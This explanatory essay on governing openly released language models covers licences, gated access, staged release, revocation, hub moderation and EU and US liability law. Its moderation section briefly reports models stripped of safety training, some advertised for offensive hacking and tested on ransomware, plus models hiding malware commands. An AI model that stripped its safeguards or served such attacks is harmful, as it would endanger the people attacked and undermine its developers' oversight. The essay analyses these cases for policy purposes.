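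An individual also has to discover the violation. A program can search public code for a model's name and show that someone uses the model, but often not what for. McDuff and colleagues (2025) say that small organisations may struggle to find violations without better tools, and mention hidden marks in a model or its output as a possible aid. The counterfeiter prints his leaflets and puts them in packets, so there is no code to search. Even if the hobbyist found a packet, she would need to identify him and pay a lawyer, perhaps in another country.

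A behavioural-use licence works best on people who want to avoid breaking it. A company's lawyer may well refuse to approve a product that violates a licence, even if its enforceability is doubtful, because a dispute would be expensive. A criminal who already risks prison for selling fake medicine won't be deterred by the prospect of a claim for breach of contract.

### The 500 most downloaded models

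Chae and colleagues argue that cards are insufficient because they describe a model without setting rules for its use or saying who is responsible. They looked at the documents that came with Hugging Face's 500 most downloaded models in January 2026:

| Document | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Stated licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The count of policies leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither their cards nor their licences mention it. Including them would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving them out makes sense, though, because someone who downloads a Qwen model has no obvious way to know the policy exists.

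Over 61% of the models have permissive open-source licences, which can conflict with a separate policy restricting use. Apache 2.0 gives everybody broad rights to use the work without having to accept anything first. If a developer publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and forbids medical use on another page, a user can reasonably reply that the licence already allowed it. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that sit behind a link and that the user never clearly accepted.

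The proposed remedy is a more detailed safety card, a standard policy, and a modified Apache licence that contains the policy. This would remove the contradictions, so an honest developer could find out what was allowed. The counterfeiter could still ignore all three documents. The analysis counted documents and searched them for safety-related words, but it didn't measure what users did, so it can't show that models with all three documents are misused less.

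Besides action in the courts, Chae and colleagues suggest requiring people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, letting users report misuse, making well-documented models more visible, and having hubs restrict models that people repeatedly misuse. Requiring acknowledgement would at least make it harder for users to claim they never saw the rules.

### Three ways to give people access

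A developer who wants more than a promise has to control access. The main options differ in what the developer can do after somebody starts using the model:

| | Hosted access | Gated download | Unrestricted download |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can see | Each account's requests, answers and timing | Who applied, and the purpose they gave | The number of downloads |
| What she can change | The model, filters and limits, for everyone at once | The conditions for new applicants, and future versions | The card and future versions |
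| What she can withdraw | One account or the whole service | Permission for further downloads, but not existing copies | The download page, but not existing copies |
| What it costs her | Computing for every request, and time to deal with abuse | Time to review applications, or very little if approval is automatic | Almost nothing |
| What it costs the user | Some privacy, and dependence on the developer | Giving a name, and perhaps waiting | A suitable computer |

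Hosting a model is expensive for one person. A hobbyist who rents a single graphics processor at $2 an hour pays $1,440 for a 30-day month, even if nobody uses the model. If she instead requires people to apply for access, reviewing 200 applications at five minutes each would take almost 17 hours, and she would have no easy way to check the answers. A counterfeiter can give "patient education" as the intended use, which is roughly what an honest clinic would write.

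Controlled access stops working once an approved user publishes a copy of the model that anyone can download. Blocking the original, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan, doesn't remove the copies.

### Controls on a hosted service

A rate limit caps how many requests one account can make in a given time. A patient rarely needs more than a few leaflets a day, so the hobbyist could allow each account 20 a day. A bot that posts once a minute, like the one that used Philosopher AI on Reddit, would need 1,440 answers a day and therefore 72 accounts. The limit would not stop the counterfeiter, who may need only one leaflet.

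Automated-use detection flags behaviour that is unusual in people, such as evenly spaced requests all night. It has to cover every route to the model, including any phone app. It can block honest users, such as a clinic that processes all its leaflets overnight.

Without a log of requests and answers, a developer who hears about a harmful leaflet can't tell which account produced it, or whether the model made the same mistake for other people. But the log would also contain the leaflets that patients paste in, which reveal which medicines they take, and so perhaps that they have HIV or schizophrenia. Such records can leak, as AI Dungeon's stories did.

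The hobbyist could record only the time and length of each request, which is enough to detect most bots but useless for investigating a wrong dose. She could also keep the text for a week and then delete it, unless a user reports a problem. This seems a reasonable compromise if she tells users before they paste anything in. A week's text can still leak, so patients whom a leak would harm most may be better off running the model on their own computers.

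Removing an account stops a user only until they open another. Requiring a phone number or payment makes opening one harder, but also excludes some honest users and gives the developer more personal data to protect. Solaiman and colleagues note similar problems with age and country checks, and add that blocking a whole region also denies its people the model's benefits.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few people first and widens it as she learns what goes wrong. A hobbyist might start by giving two clinics access to a hosted version, then open it to the public with a rate limit, and publish the weights only after several months.

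A trial works best for finding common, honest mistakes. If one user in 200 asks for a dose without pasting in a leaflet, a trial with 1,000 users should reveal about five such questions, and the hobbyist can fix the problem while she still controls every copy. A trial is much less likely to reveal rare abuse. If one user in 100,000 is a counterfeiter, he has only a 1% chance of being among the first 1,000, and no chance if she invites only clinics she knows.

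The developer should also decide in advance what results would stop the next stage, such as more than one wrong dose in 500 leaflets. Otherwise she may call the delay a safety measure but still release the model on schedule, whatever errors she finds.

Some developers combine staged release with a licence. The *SafeTune* project, which makes software for repairing safety training, is publishing models that refuse fewer harmful requests because of fine-tuning, so that others can check its results. It is releasing them in stages, under a licence that allows research and auditing but forbids commercial use and weakening the safety of models in service. The project describes this restriction as the mechanism that limits the dual-use risk. That overstates the licence's effect, because many unrestricted versions already exist. But the licence may keep a careless company from putting one of the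 weakened models into a product.

### Do the controls mostly burden honest users?

Critics of these controls say that honest users fill in the forms, wait for approval and give up their privacy, while determined abusers lie or find another copy. Henderson and Lemley add that usage restrictions discourage good-faith research. For example, testing whether a model will write fake medicine leaflets may break its licence.

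Defenders of controlled access reply that most misusers aren't determined. A bored teenager who wants to flood a message board may give up if he has to apply for access under his own name. This is plausible, because small obstacles deter people from many things, but nobody seems to have measured this effect for language models.

The answer also depends on the kind of obstacle the developer chooses. Suppose 10,000 people want a model, 20 of them would misuse it casually, and a long form deters a tenth of everyone. The form turns away 998 honest users and only 2 misusers. If the developer instead asks for a verified name, perhaps half of the misusers (10 people) will leave, but only 2% of the honest users (about 200). A good obstacle deters misusers much more than other people. A week's wait probably doesn't, while asking for a name might, although some honest people also have good reasons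 to stay anonymous.

Defenders also say that cards, licences and gates record what the developer did not permit. This can help people who are trying to behave well. A web developer at a clinic can check whether a planned use is allowed, and a hub's moderators can compare an application with the model's conditions. But the conditions have to be specific. A moderator can quickly identify a violation of "do not answer questions about doses without a leaflet", whereas "no illegal use" adds nothing to what the moderator already knows.

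How much inconvenience access controls should impose depends on the model. Few people had a legitimate use for GPT-4chan, and most of them were researchers used to signing agreements, so strict controls would have caused little inconvenience. The leaflet model might have thousands of legitimate users, many of them ill or in a hurry. Controlling access to it would mostly keep out patients, since the counterfeiter can manage without it.

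## Can a release be undone, and what do platforms and the law require?

Deleting a model from a hub stops new downloads from that page, but anyone who already has a copy can still use it and upload it elsewhere. In April 2024 Microsoft published the language model WizardLM 2 on Hugging Face, then quickly deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. Gagnon and colleagues note that people had already downloaded and reshared it.

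Announcing a removal in advance gives people time to make copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, a hub for image models, decided in May 2025 to ban models that imitate real people. Some users had been using these models to make pornography. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and users organised an archive on a chat server and moved the models to Hugging Face.

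### What a developer can lawfully withdraw

Gagnon and colleagues explain that the usual open-source licences grant permission permanently. Apache 2.0 ends a user's patent rights if that user sues somebody over patents in the work, and version 3 of the GPL ends the rights of users who break its terms and don't fix the breach in time. MIT and BSD licences don't mention withdrawal. None of these licences lets a developer withdraw permission from people who have kept to the terms.

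The leaflet hobbyist can therefore stop distributing her model, release the next version under a stricter licence, and object when somebody breaks the old licence, but she can't order a law-abiding clinic to stop using the version it already has.

Gagnon and colleagues propose a "modifiable" licence, which a developer would have to choose at release. It would let her require all users to move to a newer version, accept a new restriction or stop using the model. She would have to treat them alike, act in good faith to prevent harm or liability, and give them time to comply (30 days in one example). Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on her notice too.

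The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' rights, holds that software isn't free if its developer can revoke the licence of someone who has done nothing wrong. Companies may also hesitate to build a product on a model they could lose in a month. Gagnon and colleagues reply that many companies already design products to work with several language models, though they concede that replacing one takes a lot of testing.

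The notice also has to reach people. Copies of a model don't send data back to the original page, so the proposal includes no "kill switch". A clinic with a lawyer would probably comply with a revocation, but the counterfeiter would ignore it. If copyright doesn't protect model weights, the developer may also have little to revoke.

### What still helps after a release

Suppose a pharmacist tells the hobbyist that her model sometimes leaves out pregnancy warnings. She may want to delete the page, but that would also remove the easiest place to warn people who already have the model. She would usually do more good by replacing the faulty files with a corrected version and putting a notice at the top of the page, such as this invented one:

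> Versions 1.0 and 1.1 sometimes leave out the pregnancy warning. Please stop using them and download version 1.2. If you gave patients leaflets made with an older version, check those leaflets against the originals.

The notice may also affect who is legally responsible. Gagnon and colleagues argue that a company could be negligent if it knows about a security hole in a free component but keeps distributing its product without installing the fix. The same reasoning would apply to a clinic that read the hobbyist's notice and kept using version 1.0.

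She should write directly to any repackagers she can find, because their compressed copies will keep the fault until they convert the new version. She should also publish a contact address, because reporting a model to the hub opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. That is fine for reporting a missing warning, but a patient may not want to describe an illness in public, and a public report that a model writes threats well could attract people who want to use it for that.

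Finally, she should keep an incident record with the date, the model version, what the model wrote, who reported it and what she changed. If a second complaint arrives six months later, the record will help her tell whether it concerns the old fault or a new one. She could also submit serious cases to the AI Incident Database, where other people building medical tools might find them.

### Hugging Face's content policy

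Hugging Face had no content policy for a case like GPT-4chan in 2022. It has since written one, and *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises consent, both to what users see and to how others represent them. Consent is a useful test for a fake nude photograph but less useful for a model that can write malicious software, because the eventual victims have no connection with the model until somebody attacks them.

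The policy covers such models separately. It bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. It also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code.

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* adds that uploaders must take steps before publishing to minimise the risk that others could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content or close accounts, and an uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute body.

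Some violations are easy to recognise. *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) reports that Hugging Face blocked five models containing hidden commands meant to start malicious software. The files endangered the people who downloaded them, so Hugging Face didn't have to guess how anyone would use the models.

Unrestricted versions are much harder to judge. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published on the AI news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same maker's other unrestricted models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could get by accepting conditions. A different developer's version, described as built for offensive cybersecurity, also stayed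 up. Its creators said they had tested it by having it produce ransomware and programs that record keystrokes.

Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others up. He adds that the issue has become more important since the chipmaker Nvidia bought the company.

### Is an unrestricted model designed for attack?

The policy's ban depends on the word "designed", and a model that refuses nothing may not be designed for any particular purpose. The developer of a program for removing restrictions told Stokel-Walker that the program merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought offering such models to everyone was different. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make these models possible, said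 he felt torn.

The hub could quickly judge a model by its maker's description, but the maker of a banned model can upload it again under a blander name. Even an honest label such as "offensive" may be ambiguous, because security testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, also use that word for their work.

Judging models by ability would catch the renamed copy, but also the ordinary GLM-5.3, whose predecessor Hugging Face's staff relied on to investigate the July 2026 break-in. It would be fairer to judge a model by what its maker changed. Someone who trained a model on examples of ransomware and published the results as a selling point has designed it for something more specific than answering questions. Checking this for thousands of models would take time and expertise, though moderators could start with the most downloaded.

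The hub has less excuse for inaction when an application runs on its own site, because it can disable the application without tracking down downloaded copies. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of the nine top image tools would undress a woman on a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and French authorities. These are image tools, but the hub can disable hosted text applications in the same way.

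The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let people report illegal content and to explain removals to uploaders. A model isn't illegal merely because it refuses nothing, so the Act doesn't settle what hosts must do about unrestricted models. In the United States, Gagnon and colleagues found established takedown rules for copyright but no clear legal standard for harmful AI models.

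### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can competently perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of text takes roughly that many. When somebody uploads such a model to a hub, the provider is normally the model's developer, not the hub. In a volunteer project like BLOOM, the provider is usually the coordinator.

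The Act covers models only if they are supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they are free. A pure hobbyist may therefore fall outside it. However, the Commission lists uploading a model to a hub as an example of putting it on the market, and leaves individual cases open.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform people who build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Free and open-source releases are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but they still require the copyright policy and training summary, neither of which does much about misuse. Only providers of models with "systemic risk", including open-source providers, must test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.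 The Act presumes this risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, and release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A research-only licence doesn't qualify. The Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights, so a ban on writing leaflets for fake medicine would probably be allowed. A licence that the developer can revoke at will seems less likely to qualify.

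A developer loses the exemption by charging for access or by offering the model only on a website that carries paid adverts. Collecting users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer uses it strictly for security. A hobbyist who gates access can therefore ask for names to keep out abusers, but would lose the exemption by using those names for marketing.

### The threshold for people who modify models

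Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. The Commission's usual test is:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used for the original training

The computing needed to train a model of a given size is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the hobbyist's starting model has 8 billion weights and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens, she would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. If each leaflet and its plain version together come to 5,000 tokens, three passes through all 3,000 pairs would use 45 million tokens, about 1/110,000 of the threshold.

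If she can't find or estimate the compute used in the original training, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so her fine-tuning needs about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 15,000 times less than the lower threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that they then have to document only their own changes.

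This test spares harmless hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but it measures the computing used to modify a model rather than the danger of the result. Someone can remove a powerful model's restrictions with very little computing and stay far below the threshold. The Commission's underlying criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the restrictions from a model that is good at hacking might well do so, and because the guidelines aren't binding, the EU's Court of Justice could eventually rule that it does.

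Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### A hobbyist starts to charge

Suppose the leaflet hobbyist lives in the EU. She publishes her model for free under Apache 2.0, and six months later she starts charging patients €5 a month for a hosted version.

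Charging gives her no new duties as a model provider under the AI Act, because her fine-tuning was too small to make her one. If she had trained a general-purpose model from scratch, she would keep the open-source exemption as long as anyone could still download the model for free, because the Commission doesn't count optional paid services as charging for the model. If she offered only the paid version, she would lose the exemption and have to provide the full documentation. Her website must make clear to patients that they are dealing with an AI, whether or not she charges. If she advertises the service for working out doses, it may also count as a medical device, which would bring much stricter rules.

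The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes it far more important whether a developer charges for a model. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This exclusion covers the hobbyist's original release but not her paid service. If a company builds the free model into a product it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the model's defects. Gagnon and colleagues point out that supplying free software in return for personal data can also count as commercial.

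A parent who pays €5, asks for a dose and gets a dangerous answer might therefore have a good claim. The court would consider the safety the public is entitled to expect, including under reasonably foreseeable use, and would give little weight to what the hobbyist anticipated. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes some careless misuse, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The hobbyist can't exclude this liability in her terms of service. Since she still controls the hosted model, she could also be liable for failing to provide a safety update.

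The people who take the counterfeiter's tablets would have a much weaker claim against the model's developer, because the tablets injured them and the model worked as it should when it wrote the leaflet.

The legal position of the free download is less clear if she leaves it up to attract paying customers, because a court might treat it as part of the same business. She would be wise to get legal advice, repeat her tests and ask about insurance before she takes the first payment.

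National negligence law can apply even to a free model, but the injured person normally has to show that the developer was at fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### American law and the argument over open weights

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is also aimed at large developers. Even if its original training counts toward the total, the leaflet model took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, less than 1% of California's threshold.

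Other California laws have no such size limit, so a small developer can still have duties under them. One requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or paid, to publish a summary of its training data, and it covers substantial changes made by fine-tuning. Another prevents people who developed or modified an AI system from arguing in their defense in court that it acted autonomously.

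President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In July 2025, his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. Congress has not passed a general ban on publishing weights, although GLM-5.3 revived the argument for one in 2026.

Supporters of restrictions point out that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. Opponents reply that an American ban would not stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. Both are right, but a ban could also cover hubs such as Hugging Face, and losing that site would make foreign models less convenient to find. Courts might object to a ban, because some American judges have treated computer code as speech. It is unclear whether that protection extends to model weights, which are billions of numbers that no human wrote.

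### When making a model is a crime

Some criminal laws written before language models became popular cover tools made for abuse. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally make or supply a program designed primarily for hacking, if they intend somebody to use it for that. The UK's Computer Misuse Act also covers people who supply a program believing it is likely to be used for hacking. The UK's Fraud Act allows up to ten years in prison for making or supplying a program or data for use in fraud.

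These offences depend mainly on what the maker knew or intended. WormGPT's adverts are the kind of evidence a prosecutor would want. The leaflet hobbyist has never invited a crime, so she is at little risk under these laws. A person who publishes an unrestricted version without comment falls somewhere between these two cases. British prosecutors consider, among other things, whether a tool has a widespread legitimate use, which would help many makers of such models.

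Legislators have gone further with sexual images. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, includes an offence of making or supplying an AI image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse material. In June 2026 the EU's legislators amended the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announces a ban on "nudifier" apps, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendments also restrict AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Breaking the nudifier ban isn't in itself a crime, because the AI Act works through fines on companies and individuals.

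### Should developers pay for misuse they could foresee?

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov et al., 2024) favours strict laws on the use of AI but argues that developers should not be liable for improper or illegal use unless they built the model to encourage it. This would protect the volunteers behind GPT-J and leave WormGPT's seller liable. It would also keep people publishing, because a hobbyist who could lose her house over a stranger's crime would probably stop, while a large company could hire lawyers and continue.

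The drawback is that a developer could recognise an obvious danger, do nothing about it and owe the victims nothing. Victims often have nobody else to sue, because the abuser is anonymous or has no money. People who would hold developers responsible for foreseeable misuse add that a developer can sometimes prevent an injury with an afternoon's work. Gagnon and colleagues note that existing law limits developers' protection. Many courts won't enforce a disclaimer that covers gross negligence, and one in a licence may not bind a patient who uses the model through somebody else's website.

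Foreseeability alone is too broad a test, however, since anyone can foresee that a fluent model might write scams. Negligence law narrows it by asking whether the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as a comparison, which in slightly modernised form is:

a developer is careless if the cost of a precaution < the expected harm it would prevent

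Suppose the hobbyist could spend a day, worth €300, teaching her model to refuse questions about doses, and this would halve a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury costing €1 million. That would prevent €500 of expected harm, so she would be careless not to do it. She could spend another €300 trying to block the counterfeiter, but he would photocopy a real leaflet instead. So she isn't careless if she doesn't try, even though she foresaw what he would do.

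Nobody knows these probabilities, and a judge who has heard about an injured child may overestimate how obvious the danger was. Legislators could make the outcome more predictable by requiring courts to presume that an unpaid developer was careful if she had tested the model, published specific warnings and responded to reports. The presumption wouldn't protect anyone who had advertised a model for crime. Meeting these conditions might take a hobbyist a weekend, but some people injured by a carefully made free model would still get no compensation.
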